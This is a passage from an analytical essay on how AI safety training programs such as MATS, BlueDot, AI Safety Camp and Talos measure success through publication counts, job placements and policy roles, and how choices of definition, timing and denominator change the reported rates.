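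Arb considered 7.9% the most reasonable rate and estimated, with 70% confidence, that the camp would convert 5–10% of participants if it continued unchanged. This seems sensible, and Arb deserves some credit for not advertising the 20.8%, given who had commissioned the work. But with 8 successes among 101 people, chance alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. At the higher budget, that range implies a cost of $20,000 to $74,000 per researcher.

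The 7.9% also depends on Arb's reading of individual careers, which could be wrong in either direction. Some of the 8 may already have been on their way into the field, as Arb acknowledges, because the camp attracts people interested in AI safety. But Arb also filtered out anyone with earlier research experience in AI, which would exclude an experienced machine-learning researcher who switched to safety because of the camp, even though that would be an excellent result.

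A broader definition of publication wouldn't necessarily raise the rate. If forum posts counted, more people would have published after the camp, but more would also have published before it. A participant who wrote a LessWrong post in 2019 and her first paper in 2023 would count as a success if only papers counted, but would be excluded if posts did too.

Arb's own cost estimates combine its 5–10% range with the two budgets:

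| | 10% of participants | 5% of participants |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 budget | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 budget | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The assessment's summary gives only the two middle figures, as "roughly $12–30K per researcher", and AI Safety Camp quoted that range as a preliminary result when it appealed for donations. The range is misleading because it pairs the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high rate. A donor who knew the camp would spend $300,000 should have expected a cost of $30,000 to $60,000 per researcher.

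Arb compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers. A year of funding cost an average of $53,000 for someone learning research skills and about $80,000 for a researcher. Arb tentatively concluded that creating a researcher through the camp was slightly more valuable than funding a typical existing project. The camp looks cheap at $38,000 per researcher, but at $187,000 it costs more than two years of an existing researcher's work. The comparison also leaves out the cost of paying the new researcher afterward. As Arb points out, if the same donors cover it, they have less left for everyone else.

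Arb acknowledges that all of this assumes more AI safety research is good, that the camp harmed nobody, and that established researchers gained nothing from it. It did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research because it thought this was too difficult.

### How the venue changes the rate

Figures from MATS show how much the publication rate depends on which venues are counted. After the main program, fellows can apply to continue their research for four more months. Of the 50 who applied for the extension from April to July 2024, 36 joined. MATS reported that 75% of these fellows published results in some form, whether a paper, a forum post or code, and that 57% of those results were accepted at a conference.

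If 57% refers to the fellows who published, about 43% of the whole group had a conference paper. But later in the same review, MATS writes that around 57% "from the total cohort" had published a peer-reviewed paper. The group's publication rate is 75%, 57% or 43%, depending on which venues count and which sentence is correct. It's also unclear how much of the publication data came from surveys. Sixteen fellows answered a survey near the end of the extension, and 18 took part in a follow-up about five months later. If the 75% covered only those 18 and the other 18 had published nothing, the rate for all 36 would be 38%.

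The gap was larger in a later survey of alumni, which MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025. Of 20 respondents from one cohort, 15 (75%) had published something since the program, but only 6 (30%) had a paper at a top conference. MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and suggests treating the results as an upper bound.

Publication rates should be much lower for an introductory course, whose participants have only read and discussed AI safety for 30 hours. Fellows in the extension had already spent ten weeks on research with a mentor, and most felt they were still far from publishable results. They then worked full time for another four months.

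Even among these fellows, publishing did not reliably lead to a job. Of the 18 who took part in the follow-up, 3 were unemployed, and MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and then did so.

### How long publication takes

Staff of a short course often follow up after about six months, which is too early for most research to have been published. In 2024, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, closed submissions on May 22 and announced decisions in late September. A participant who finished a course in January, spent four months on a project and submitted a paper on the last day would have learned whether it was accepted eight months after the course. If the reviewers rejected it, she would have had to try another conference. MATS wrote after its summer 2023 program that it's hard to evaluate someone's research and career until 3 to 12 months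 have passed.

MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives publication counts by cohort, as they stood in about May 2026:

| Cohort | People | With at least one publication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| 6.1 | 33 | 31 | 94% |
| 7.0 | 27 | 19 | 70% |
| 7.1 | 46 | 37 | 80% |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| 8.1 | 75 | 47 | 63% |
| 9.0 | 87 | 12 | 14% |

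Cohort 6.0 had about two years to publish, while cohort 9.0 had only about six months. The difference between 62% and 14% is therefore probably due more to time than to the quality of either program. A funder who compared the two figures without checking the dates would conclude that MATS had got much worse.

Cohorts ending in ".1" appear to consist of people who stayed for the extension, since MATS assigns each person to the last cohort they joined. These people published more than those who left after the main program in the same season. The extra months probably helped, but MATS also selected people for the extension partly based on their research plans, so the table can't show how much the extension itself contributed. The figures also need some caution because the analysis is unsigned and gives the number of published fellows in cohort 9.0 as 12 in one place and 13 in another.

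Arb chose older camps so that participants would have had time to publish, but its results therefore describe the camp as it used to be. The camp grew from 32 participants in its fourth edition to 130 in its ninth, and a rate measured on small groups may not hold for larger ones.

### People and work that the count misses

Many people do useful work on AI safety without publishing. Engineers build the tools that researchers use, policy staff write internal advice for ministries, and researchers at AI companies can't always share their results. Sometimes a researcher should not publish, for instance when she has found a way to make a model help with a weapon and tells only the model's developer.

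AI Safety Camp counts 43 jobs in AI safety and 10 new organizations among its alumni's achievements, and someone can take a job or start an organization without writing a paper. Its 2025 edition included a project to help grow PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. If success meant publishing research, the members of that team could have achieved their goal and still counted as failures.

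This matters more if the field is short of people other than researchers. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that it is, citing a survey in which 25 leaders in effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, most wanted to recruit people with leadership, policy and media skills. The post counts over 20 full-time AI safety fellowships, only three of them for people who don't want to do research. If introductory courses also aimed for publications, they would have a reason to favor future researchers, and the shortage could get worse.

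### Quantity and quality

Counting publications rewards participants for splitting one result into three papers, or for posting a weak result they would otherwise have dropped. Counting people with at least one publication removes the incentive to split results, but not the incentive to post weak ones. It also counts one paper by five participants as five successes. AI tools that help write code and text probably reduce the effort each paper takes, so a course whose publication rate rose between 2023 and 2026 may not have improved.

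A publication is also surprisingly weak evidence that someone's research plans were good. MATS fellows write a research plan during the program, and reviewers score it. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared these scores with later publications for 263 fellows in three cohorts. The correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Perhaps the reviewers couldn't tell good plans from bad ones, or publication depends more on the mentor and the topic. The most recent cohort also had little time to publish. None of these explanations gives an evaluator much reason to treat a publication as a sign of good judgment about what to work on.

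Earlier publications are a better guide to who will publish. MATS could predict who would publish moderately well from application data alone. When its models compared a fellow who later published with one who didn't, they scored the first higher 72–78% of the time, where chance would give 50%. MATS tested the models on the same people it had used to build them, so the figure for new fellows is probably lower. A score for the applicant's publication record contributed the most to the predictions in the two most recent cohorts. Cream skimming is therefore possible with this endpoint too. Arb's rule of counting only first publications stops a course from gaining by admitting published authors, but not by admitting doctoral students who are about to publish their first paper.

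Citations take even longer to accumulate than publications. Fellows in MATS cohort 6.0 had a mean of 33 citations, compared with about 2 in cohort 9.0. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, because a paper can attract attention for having a fashionable topic.

Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) now asks some grant applicants for their ten best publications from the past ten years instead of a full list. NHMRC's interim evaluation of its own policy, *Top 10 in 10 pubs evaluation report*, found more emphasis on quality after the first year and no unintended change in which career stages or research areas received funding.

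An introductory course could ask each alumnus for one piece of work and pay an outside researcher to read it without knowing which course the author took. At the rate Arb found, a course with 100 participants would have about 20 first-time authors, so the reading might take a few days. The researcher could also accept code, policy memos and unpublished reports, which would include some of the engineers and policy staff whom a count of publications leaves out.

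## Taking a paid AI safety job

A count of jobs includes most of the engineers and policy staff whom a count of publications misses. A job is also decent evidence of ability, because an employer has usually interviewed the person, compared her with other candidates and decided to pay her. But programs differ on which jobs count. For BlueDot's 2022 course, the strictest rule gives a rate one sixth as high as the loosest.

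### Which jobs count

The simplest rule is to count anyone who works for an employer on a list. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, names some obvious candidates: the research organizations Apollo, Redwood, METR and Epoch; the think tanks RAND and GovAI; the UK's AI Security Institute; and Anthropic's safety teams. A rule about duties is also necessary, because many people at RAND study other subjects and Bergal includes only the safety teams at Anthropic. An evaluator therefore has to find out what each person works on, which a LinkedIn profile often doesn't show.

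BlueDot's 2022 evaluation and Kairos's recent count both include only full-time or nearly full-time work. That leaves out a computer-science lecturer who spends one day a week on safety research, although five such lecturers put in as many hours as one full-time researcher. An evaluator could add up hours instead of people, but she would need a survey to find out how many hours each person works.

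Internships are harder to classify. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he nearly took a finance job after his degree but instead spent a year on three AI safety internships. He describes the first as "kind of useless impact wise" and the third as "a bit of a mess". But the year convinced him that he had realistic job options in the field, and he accepted an offer from Anthropic. Someone who checked on him during that year would have recorded a success only if internships counted.

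Grants raise a similar problem. Marius Hobbhahn began doing safety research on the side in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He then paused his PhD, joined MATS and founded Apollo Research. If a job requires an employer, he had no AI safety job until he founded Apollo. Excluding people like him seems wrong, but a grant may run out after a few months, and a grantmaker may have vetted the recipient less closely than an employer would. An evaluator can avoid most of these arguments by reporting internships and grants on separate lines.

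### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact used a fairly demanding rule for its 2022 alignment course, counting alumni as successes only if they were working roughly full time on AI safety in early 2024. Staff surveyed them and searched their public profiles for "signs of AI safety-motivated work", but BlueDot doesn't specify whether it counted interns, doctoral students or people living on grants. Some of the 123 successes may therefore not have had a paid job in the usual sense.

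The course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 if BlueDot spent that much on each of the 342 people who received offers. Three rates and three costs follow:

| Who counts as a success | People | Share of the 342 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone working on AI safety in 2024 | 123 | 36% | £1,220 |
| Those who were not already doing so when the course began | 105 | 31% | £1,430 |
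| Those whom BlueDot credits the course with redirecting | 20 | 6% | £7,520 |

BlueDot reports 37% for the first rate, which would require at least 125 successes. The second rate assumes that all 18 people who already worked on AI safety at the start still did so in 2024. If three of them had left, 108 of the 123 would be newcomers.

The third rate depends on staff judgment. When they applied, 20 of the newcomers either planned a career outside AI safety or had no career plans. Staff compared their applications with what they did afterwards, read their survey answers, and decided that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. The evaluation's conclusion, however, credits the course with all 20. If the right number is 15, the cost rises to about £10,000 per person. If it is 11, the smallest possible majority, the cost is about £13,700.

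Even "most" may be an overstatement. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and got many people interested in AI who had never taken a course, so staff could not easily tell whether ChatGPT or the course had mattered more. BlueDot also gives no response rate for the survey, so some of the 20 may never have explained why they changed their plans. On the other hand, the 6% counts none of the other 85 newcomers, who already wanted to work on AI safety but had not started. Some of them would probably have given up without the course. BlueDot believes the course helped them find good roles sooner, but does not estimate how much sooner.

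It would help to know how many of the 342 had shown no interest in an AI safety career at the start. If there were 40, half of them ended up in the field, which would be remarkable, but if there were 200, only a tenth did. BlueDot should be able to get this number from the application forms.

### The current 25% claim

BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates are in "impactful roles" within six months. This figure and the 31% from 2022 may count different jobs, held by different groups of people, so they don't show that the courses now do nearly as well in a quarter of the time. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programs in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found no definition, denominator or method behind the 25%.

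If 25% of all BlueDot alumni had AI safety jobs, they would make up most of the field. BlueDot claims more than 10,000 alumni, and 25% of 10,000 is 2,500. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, estimates that the whole field has the equivalent of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, while BlueDot Impact's Dewi Erwan estimates 2,000 to 3,000 people. "Graduates" must therefore mean a smaller group, such as people who finished recent courses, or "impactful roles" must include a good deal of other work.

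That other work may include jobs in pandemic prevention, since BlueDot Impact also teaches biosecurity. BlueDot offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their job and move into the field. If grant recipients count as having landed a role, BlueDot could raise its rate by making more grants.

Other programs do this too. LASR Labs, which runs a research program, claims that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but Thomas-Walters found the figure only in recruitment posts. Talos, a policy fellowship, published its 70% figure in a donation appeal, but gave the underlying numbers, 58 of 83 alumni. None of the 17 programs had announced its outcome measures before a cohort began. This matters particularly for jobs, because someone who has already seen where alumni ended up can choose a definition of "impactful" that includes most of them.

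A six-month figure can be more informative when it comes with a comparison, as it does for one career program outside the field. Braven's *2026 Jobs Report* (2026) states that 57% of the college students who completed its program and graduated in 2025 had a "quality" outcome within six months, compared with 45% of their peers nationally, and that the rate ranged from 41% to 69% across partner colleges. Braven may not have caused the 12-point gap, since students who sign up for a career program may be keener than their peers. But the national figure gives readers a baseline, which they don't have for BlueDot's 25%.

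### ARENA's results on the last day

ARENA, the engineering bootcamp in London, has four criteria for success: recruiting strong participants, teaching them machine-learning skills for safety work, integrating them into the AI safety community, and speeding up their move into an AI safety career. Only the last concerns jobs. ARENA does not consider itself an entry-level program, but its report on the course that ended in June 2026 illustrates how early measurement can mislead.

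ARENA surveyed all 26 people who completed the course, once before it began and again on the last day. A 100% response rate is rare in this field, and ARENA got it by asking before anyone went home. The price was that almost nobody had had time to find a job:

| Position on the last day | People |
|---|---|
| Had a confirmed full-time AI safety job starting within four months | 6 |
| Was in at least one hiring process | 6 |
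| Was applying for jobs | 8 |
| Planned to apply later | 5 |
| Did not plan to work in AI safety | 1 |

The job rate is 23%, but it would be zero without the six people who had received their offers before the course began. ARENA discloses this, but still describes the outcomes as "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool". It also calls two people "counterfactual placements" because being at ARENA led them to enter hiring processes. The word "placement" is premature, since neither had a job yet.

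The course may still have succeeded in other ways. Eight of the 26 had come from AI safety work or fellowships and wanted to learn more, and a job rate doesn't measure whether they did. On average, participants' confidence in their ability to build an AI agent rose from 4.5 to 8.3 out of 10, and their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7. ARENA adds that discovering that the field did not suit them would be equally useful. That seems right, since finding out in five weeks saves both the participant and an employer a lot of trouble, but that participant would count as a failure in a job rate.

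A last-day survey is a reasonable way to measure ARENA's first three criteria. To measure the fourth, ARENA would have to contact the same 26 people again, perhaps after six months and after two years, and leave the six earlier offers out of the result.

### Kairos's count of 80

Kairos, which runs SPAR and supports university groups, recently identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at "core" AI safety organizations after taking part in its programs. Kairos had an AI agent search for everyone in its past program data. For each apparent success, staff then confirmed by hand that the person had the job and that the employer was what they consider a "mission-aligned" organization in AI safety or policy. They describe this as a relatively high bar and the total as conservative.

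The manual check should have removed most false matches, but it would not have recovered people the agent missed. Careful people could disagree about whether a large AI company counts as "mission-aligned", and Kairos does not publish its list of employers.

Kairos also doesn't say how many participants its 80 successes came from. They would be 10% of 800 participants but only 4% of 2,000. The programs have grown fast, with SPAR quintupling in size since Kairos took it over, and many participants in the latest rounds have had little time to find a job. Including them would lower the success rate just because Kairos had expanded. It would be fairer to calculate a separate rate for each round, after the same number of months.

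Kairos looked through all its program data for a "shallow retrospective" and found about 80 successes. Thomas-Walters is therefore a little unfair in saying that Kairos has just raised $50 million on a retrospective that looked at around 80 people. Coefficient Giving, which made the grant, may also have had other evidence. But a donor with only the published figure could not tell whether Kairos's programs work unusually well or just have many participants.

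### How long to wait, and how many jobs there are

Kairos now estimates that its most promising participants take five to nine months to have an impact, instead of one to three years, and attributes the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency. If that is right, more alumni will have a job at six months than a few years ago. BlueDot's advertised rate uses a six-month window, and a course's six-month rate could rise even if the course had not improved.

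Kairos admits that it's hard to say precisely whom the estimate covers. The estimate is circular if staff came to see some people as promising partly because they moved quickly. "Impact" could also include things other than a job, such as running a student group or writing something influential. Still, Bergal, writing as a funder, also reports that people often start doing useful work within a year of getting involved, including some university students.

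A shortage of vacancies could instead lower job rates. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) reports that critics accused training programs of producing more aspiring researchers than there were jobs or training places for. He considered this a real concern at the time, and the programs have grown a great deal since. Weronika Żurek's lower estimate is that 2,000 research fellows will graduate in 2026, and the top of Kidd's range for full-time jobs in the field is 4,000. On those figures, the field would have to grow by half in a year to hire them all. Some will replace people who leave, and some already had jobs, but alumni of introductory courses will still compete with many people who have more research experience. A course's job rate could therefore fall even if the course hasn't got worse.

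Some people without an AI safety job may also be making a sensible choice. Kidd suggests that many rejected applicants would do best to build their skills by starting a computer-science PhD or working at an ordinary technology company, though he recognizes that this can be deeply unsatisfying for people who expect very advanced AI soon. An evaluator who checks on them after six months will count them as failures. She could check again after three years, or report them separately as still preparing.

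### What MATS alumni reported

MATS, a research fellowship, is much harder to enter than an introductory course, but its 2024 alumni survey shows how much a success rate can depend on whether independent researchers are counted. The survey had 72 respondents, a response rate of 46%. According to the breakdown quoted by a commenter on Bergal's post, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful.

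The share "in AI safety" is therefore 78% with independent researchers and 49% without them. The share with what most people would call a job is less clear, because the 49% includes interns, and some of the independent researchers presumably had grants. If none of the alumni who ignored the survey had a similar position, the roughly 35 people in the 49% would be only 22% of all alumni, but that assumption is surely too pessimistic.

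MATS has since advertised higher figures. In a call for summer 2026 applications, it states that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded an AI safety startup that is still active. Another call gives 75% for alumni from before 2026. That figure may be lower because it includes 2025 graduates, who had less time to find a job. Readers can't compare either figure with the 2024 survey unless they know whether it includes independent researchers.

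The survey also asked what difference MATS had made. Kidd, replying to Thomas-Walters, reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. (This is a different figure from the 78% who were in AI safety.) Another 14% said MATS had brought it forward by one to six months, and 10% by more than six months. Thomas-Walters objects that combining "possibly" and "probably", which are very different answers, hides how many people were confident. She also points out that 30% of alumni would have joined without a stipend, and argues that people this motivated would probably have entered the field on their own.

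The objection to combining the answers is good, but the point about stipends is weaker, because someone might join unpaid because she thinks she can't get a comparable mentor elsewhere. These answers are also about publications, and a person whose paper would not exist without MATS might still have found a safety job. Kidd adds that MATS mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, so it is trying to change how soon people enter the field as well as whether they do.

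A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, but its employment figures are hard to use. In *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?*, MATS gives the share of respondents in each cohort who work at an AI safety organization and the share who work at a frontier lab (a leading AI company). For the 18 people in cohort 8.1, the figures are 94% and 100%. It is hard to believe that all 18 worked at a frontier lab, let alone that nearly all also worked at a safety organization. Perhaps the answers were misread, or the column heading is wrong. The summary also puts the share at AI safety organizations at 50–80% or more, while the table has every cohort between 83% and 100%.

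The same problem affects the answers on how MATS helped. According to the summary, professional connections and a stronger résumé were the most common answers, and fewer people named direct skill development. In the table, though, research or technical skill came narrowly first, named by 32 respondents, followed by a stronger résumé (30), connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Better data is needed to tell whether training programs mainly teach people or mainly vouch for them.

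MATS seems to agree that it needs better data. Kidd wrote that an updated impact analysis was under way, and in September 2026 MATS advertised for an analyst to take charge of its alumni data. The advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), describes MATS's understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will collect career and research outcomes on a fixed schedule and have informed evaluators check random samples. The job starts by December 1, so the results may take a while.

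### Jobs at AI companies

The most contested jobs are at the companies that build frontier AI. Some critics fear that training programs supply these companies with capabilities researchers. Kidd listed this among the main criticisms of such programs in 2023, and a commenter on Bergal's 2026 post raised it again. If the critics are right, placing an alumnus at an AI company could do harm even though it raises the course's job rate.

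Defenders of the programs reply that mixed placements help AI safety more than capabilities research because the safety field is so much smaller. A commenter on Bergal's post illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which a program adds 500 people to a field of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 500 to a field of 1,000 safety researchers. Capabilities research grows by 5% and safety research by 50%, so the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. By this reasoning, a program would make the ratio worse only if it produced more than ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher.

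The evidence from MATS is far better, though its two sources give different ratios. In the 2024 survey, alumni working or interning on safety outnumbered those working on capabilities by about 35 to 1. A commenter from MATS wrote more recently that the ratio was 8 to 1 in longitudinal data. MATS might classify jobs differently in the two datasets, or alumni might have moved into capabilities work after 2024. Alumni working on capabilities might also have been less willing to tell MATS, in which case a survey would undercount them.

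A ratio of 8 to 1 still easily favors the programs. The main disagreement is over whether the ratio is the right measure, since a 5% increase in capabilities researchers might bring dangerous AI closer whatever happens to safety research. That objection isn't very strong in this example, because even if progress sped up by the full 5%, the larger safety field would still do about 43% more work in the shorter time available (1.5 ÷ 1.05 = 1.43).

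That calculation assumes that safety work does not speed up capabilities, and some critics think it does. A commenter on Kairos's announcement worries that better safety work sometimes just lets companies move faster. If a company can't release a model until its safety team has made it reliable enough for customers, hiring another safety researcher might bring the release forward. If the main obstacle to a good outcome is political, as the commenter suggests it may be, more safety researchers could make things worse. An evaluator who accepted this would not count every safety job at an AI company as a success, however few alumni went into capabilities.

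The calculation also treats all researchers as interchangeable. Another commenter on Bergal's post argues that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to get people to work on existential risk. If those efforts are to blame for all three companies, they have probably done more harm than good so far. Bergal is not persuaded, because she thinks that without those efforts the world would understand the risks less and would not have gained much time. She also expects future programs to speed up AI far less than past ones may have, because so many people and so much money now go into AI for other reasons. The companies' growth supports this last point. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, frontier AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year since 2022, so a few dozen alumni from a course would hardly change how many people they employ.

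An introductory course is unlikely to settle this dispute, but it can report its results in a way that people on either side can use. Instead of a single total, staff could give separate figures for safety teams at AI companies, other jobs at those companies, and jobs elsewhere. If a course placed 6 people in the first group, 4 in the second and 10 in the third, one reader might count the first and third groups as 16 successes, another might count only the 10 in the third, and another might subtract the 4 from that 10.

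### Whether the job lasts and fits

A first job can end quickly for ordinary reasons, such as a short contract, lost funding, a bad manager, or a partner who can't move to the same city. AI safety probably adds others, because people who believe the stakes are enormous may overwork. In a small, self-selected survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The survey can't provide a departure rate, because people who consider leaving don't always leave, and unhappy people may have been more likely to respond.

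The conversion rate can depend heavily on how an evaluator treats people who leave the field. Suppose 100 people take a course and 30 of them find an AI safety job within two years. Six of the 30 then leave the field after a few months. Of the 24 who remain, 15 have been in the field for at least a year and 9 have just started.

| Rule | Conversion rate |
|---|---|
| Has ever had an AI safety job | 30% |
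| Has one on the day of the check | 24% |
| Has one and has worked in the field for at least a year | 15% |

The last rule gives the best evidence of lasting change, but it counts the 9 recent starters as failures even though most of them may stay. The first rule still counts the 6 who left as successes. BlueDot's 2022 evaluation used the middle rule, so its 36% is more impressive than a similar rate from a program that counts everyone who ever had a job. Clay estimates that around 80% of fellows stay in AI safety, but that figure can't be used to work out how many people from introductory courses stay.

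People can also leave AI safety and return later. Rachel Weinberg, whose career Bergal describes, took a semester off to study AI safety and decided she didn't want to do research. She worked as a web developer for a while and later founded The Curve, a conference that Bergal's team has funded. Anyone who checked on her while she was a developer would have concluded that she had tried AI safety and left.

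People can also stay in jobs that don't suit them. Bergal argues that many recent hires at large safety organizations would do more good by founding or helping start organizations that recruit and train others. She has a stake in this, since her team funds such organizations and wants more applicants. But if she is right about even some of these hires, they count as complete successes in a job rate even though they are in the wrong job. BlueDot may have had something similar in mind when it published a post titled *Don't just get a job, solve the problem*.

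Some colleges already ask about fit separately. Providence College reports that 91% of its recent graduate students work in the field they wanted. An AI safety course could ask alumni whether they expect to be doing the same kind of work in a year, and whether the job uses what they are best at. Unhappy alumni might not reply, and the answers would be subjective but would show problems that an employer's name on LinkedIn can't.

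Checking whether people stay is easier. BlueDot has a list of the 123 alumni who were working on AI safety in early 2024, along with the other 219 people who received offers. Staff could look up all 342 again, using the same definition of working on AI safety, to see how many of the 123 are still in the field nearly three years later and how many of the others have since joined it.

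## Policy, operations and adjacent work

A civil servant who writes her country's rules for testing AI models may do more for safety than many researchers. She probably won't have published any papers, though, and most lists of AI safety organizations won't include her ministry. The adjacent-work endpoint is meant to count people like her, but it's hard to say which jobs it should exclude.

A research endpoint misses other people besides engineers and policy staff. Journalists publish often, but few people would call their articles research. Operations staff keep an organization running but are rarely listed as authors on its work, and a founder may spend her days hiring and raising money while her employees write the papers. Think-tank analysts publish research, but their reports don't count under a rule that requires a preprint or conference paper.

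Counting all work "related to AI" would include these people, but also many others. A bank manager who picks a customer-service chatbot does work related to AI, and so does a recruiter who hires machine-learning engineers. Suppose 100 people take a course, after which 15 find safety jobs and 40 others have jobs like the bank manager's. The course could report 15% if it counted only safety jobs, or 55% if it counted all work related to AI. Subtracting the baseline would remove anyone who already had such a job, but not a participant who changes banks and whose new job involves AI, as many jobs now do.

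### Employer, duties or reasons

An evaluator could use any of three tests to decide whom to count. An *employer test* counts people whose organization exists mainly to reduce serious risks from advanced AI. Kairos used a version of this test when its staff checked that each of its 80 successes worked at a "mission-aligned" organization. A *duties test* counts people who spend most of their time reducing these risks, wherever they work. A *reasons test* counts people who took their job mainly to reduce these risks.

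Four invented alumni show how far the tests can disagree:

- A civil servant drafts rules on how companies must test their most powerful models. Her department assigned her to the task.
- An operations manager handles payroll, visas and the office lease at an AI safety institute. He took a pay cut to work there because he worries about AI.
- A security engineer at an AI company stops outsiders from stealing its models. She took the job for the salary.
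- A consultant helps companies comply with AI laws, mostly on privacy and discrimination. He wants to learn how regulation works so that he can later join a regulator's team on advanced AI.

| | Employer test | Duties test | Reasons test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant | No | Yes | No |
| Operations manager | Yes | No | Yes |
| Security engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Consultant | No | No | Yes |

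One person passes the employer test. Two pass the duties test and two pass the reasons test, but nobody passes both. All four people are therefore successes if passing any one test is enough, but none are if all three are required. Small changes to the stories would also change the results. The civil servant would pass the reasons test if she had asked for the assignment, and would fail the duties test if her rules covered only software for screening job applicants.

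The employer test is the easiest to apply, but it works badly for governments, universities and large companies, which employ people for many purposes.

The duties test comes closest to what a funder presumably wants to know, though it takes more work to apply. It also gives odd results for support staff, since the operations manager fails it even though the institute's researchers couldn't do their jobs without his work.

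Alumni's reasons for doing their work are the hardest to check, because alumni know which answer the course staff hope to hear. Reasons also don't change the effect of the current work: a consultant who worries about advanced AI while writing privacy policies has the same effect as one who doesn't. But they may predict what people do next. The consultant who worries might join the regulator in two years, while the security engineer might leave for any company that pays more. BlueDot's 2022 search for "AI safety-motivated work" mixed reasons with duties, and it is hard to tell someone's reasons from a public profile.

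A sensible compromise would be to count people who pass the duties test, add support staff who pass the employer test, and record people's reasons without using them to decide who counts. The civil servant, the operations manager and the security engineer would then be successes, and so would the consultant if he joined the regulator's team. Readers who object to jobs at AI companies, even jobs on safety teams, would still want the engineer reported separately.

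### What policy programs count

Talos Network trains people for AI policy work in Europe through an eight-week reading group and a week in Brussels, and pays for some fellows to spend six months at a think tank or public body. Its donation appeal reports a 70% success rate (58 of 83 alumni, from 2022 to 2025). The appeal says in one place that these alumni moved into roles "directly contributing to advanced AI policy and safety", and in another that the roles directly contribute to "AI safety". Both phrases suggest that Talos judged success by what people do in their jobs, but it supports them only with a list of employers, such as the European Commission and the Centre for European Policy Studies, and doesn't explain how it assessed each person's work.

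It is also unclear whether the 58 include people on placements that Talos pays for. The Centre for European Policy Studies is listed both as a host of these placements and as an employer of successful alumni. If 8 of the 58 were on Talos placements, only 50 of 83 alumni (60%) would have found a role that somebody else paid for. The 83 may also not be all of the alumni, because the appeal mentions an alumni network of "over 100 professionals". The network may include recent graduates whom Talos left out of the 83 because they had not had time to find a job.

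Talos was asking for €200,000, so it had a reason to present its results favorably. In the same appeal, Talos reports that AI safety organizations ranked it second as a source of policy talent in a 2025 survey by 80,000 Hours. That ranking doesn't depend on how Talos classifies jobs, and it suggests that employers value its fellows, though it can't confirm the 70%.

In a separate funding proposal, Talos Network aims to have graduated more than 400 people by 2030 and moved more than 200 of them into AI policy careers. That is about half, well below the 70% it already claims. The target may be cautious, or a "career" may be harder to achieve than a "role". Talos also wants more than 10 alumni to reach "highly significant roles". A separate target for the most influential jobs is a good idea, because a single rate gives a junior analyst and a head of unit the same weight.

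The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other technologies in US federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* (2025), an advertisement for applicants, gives three rates:

| What Horizon counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Fellows who secured a placement | 100% |
| Alumni who moved into full-time policy or government roles | More than 90% |
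| Alumni who did so or entered a graduate program | 100% |

Horizon pays the fellows' salaries during the placement, so the 100% placement rate mostly shows that offices will accept a carefully chosen specialist at no cost. The jobs alumni take afterwards are better evidence, because someone other than Horizon has to pay their salaries. Including alumni in graduate programs raises the share counted as working in policy by up to ten points. Some of these students will presumably return to policy, but they haven't yet.

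An advertisement from the following year, reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), again puts the share in policy and government at over 90%, but describes the matching rate as "nearly 100%". Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found in an outside assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, that every fellow who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows at that point, and Founders Pledge cautioned that it was too early to judge the effect on careers. Horizon had placed more than 80 by the time of a later job advertisement, which refers only to "a large majority" of alumni staying.

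None of these rates is specific to AI safety. Horizon wants the government to have more technical expertise of every kind, so it rightly counts an alumna who advises a department on crop genetics as a success. An AI safety course that used Horizon's definition would count a good deal of unrelated work. The names of host offices don't help much in identifying AI safety work. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in the offices of Republican members of Congress and six in those of Democrats, with others at the Departments of Defense and Commerce and the White House, but any of them might have worked on AI safety, chip exports or vaccines.

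ERA, the research fellowship, doesn't publish a rate. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* reports over 200 fellows and names 27 alumni who are "actively working on mitigating risks from frontier AI", each with an employer. Since these are selected examples, you would learn very little from dividing 27 by 200. The list does show that ERA has a broad view of useful work, as it includes a magazine, a startup program, a grantmaker and a general foreign-policy think tank. One alumna is listed under the Centre for the Governance of AI, but according to her profile on the same page, she now works on AI governance at Microsoft. After that move, she might fail an employer test but could still pass a duties test.

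### Are generalists scarcer than researchers?

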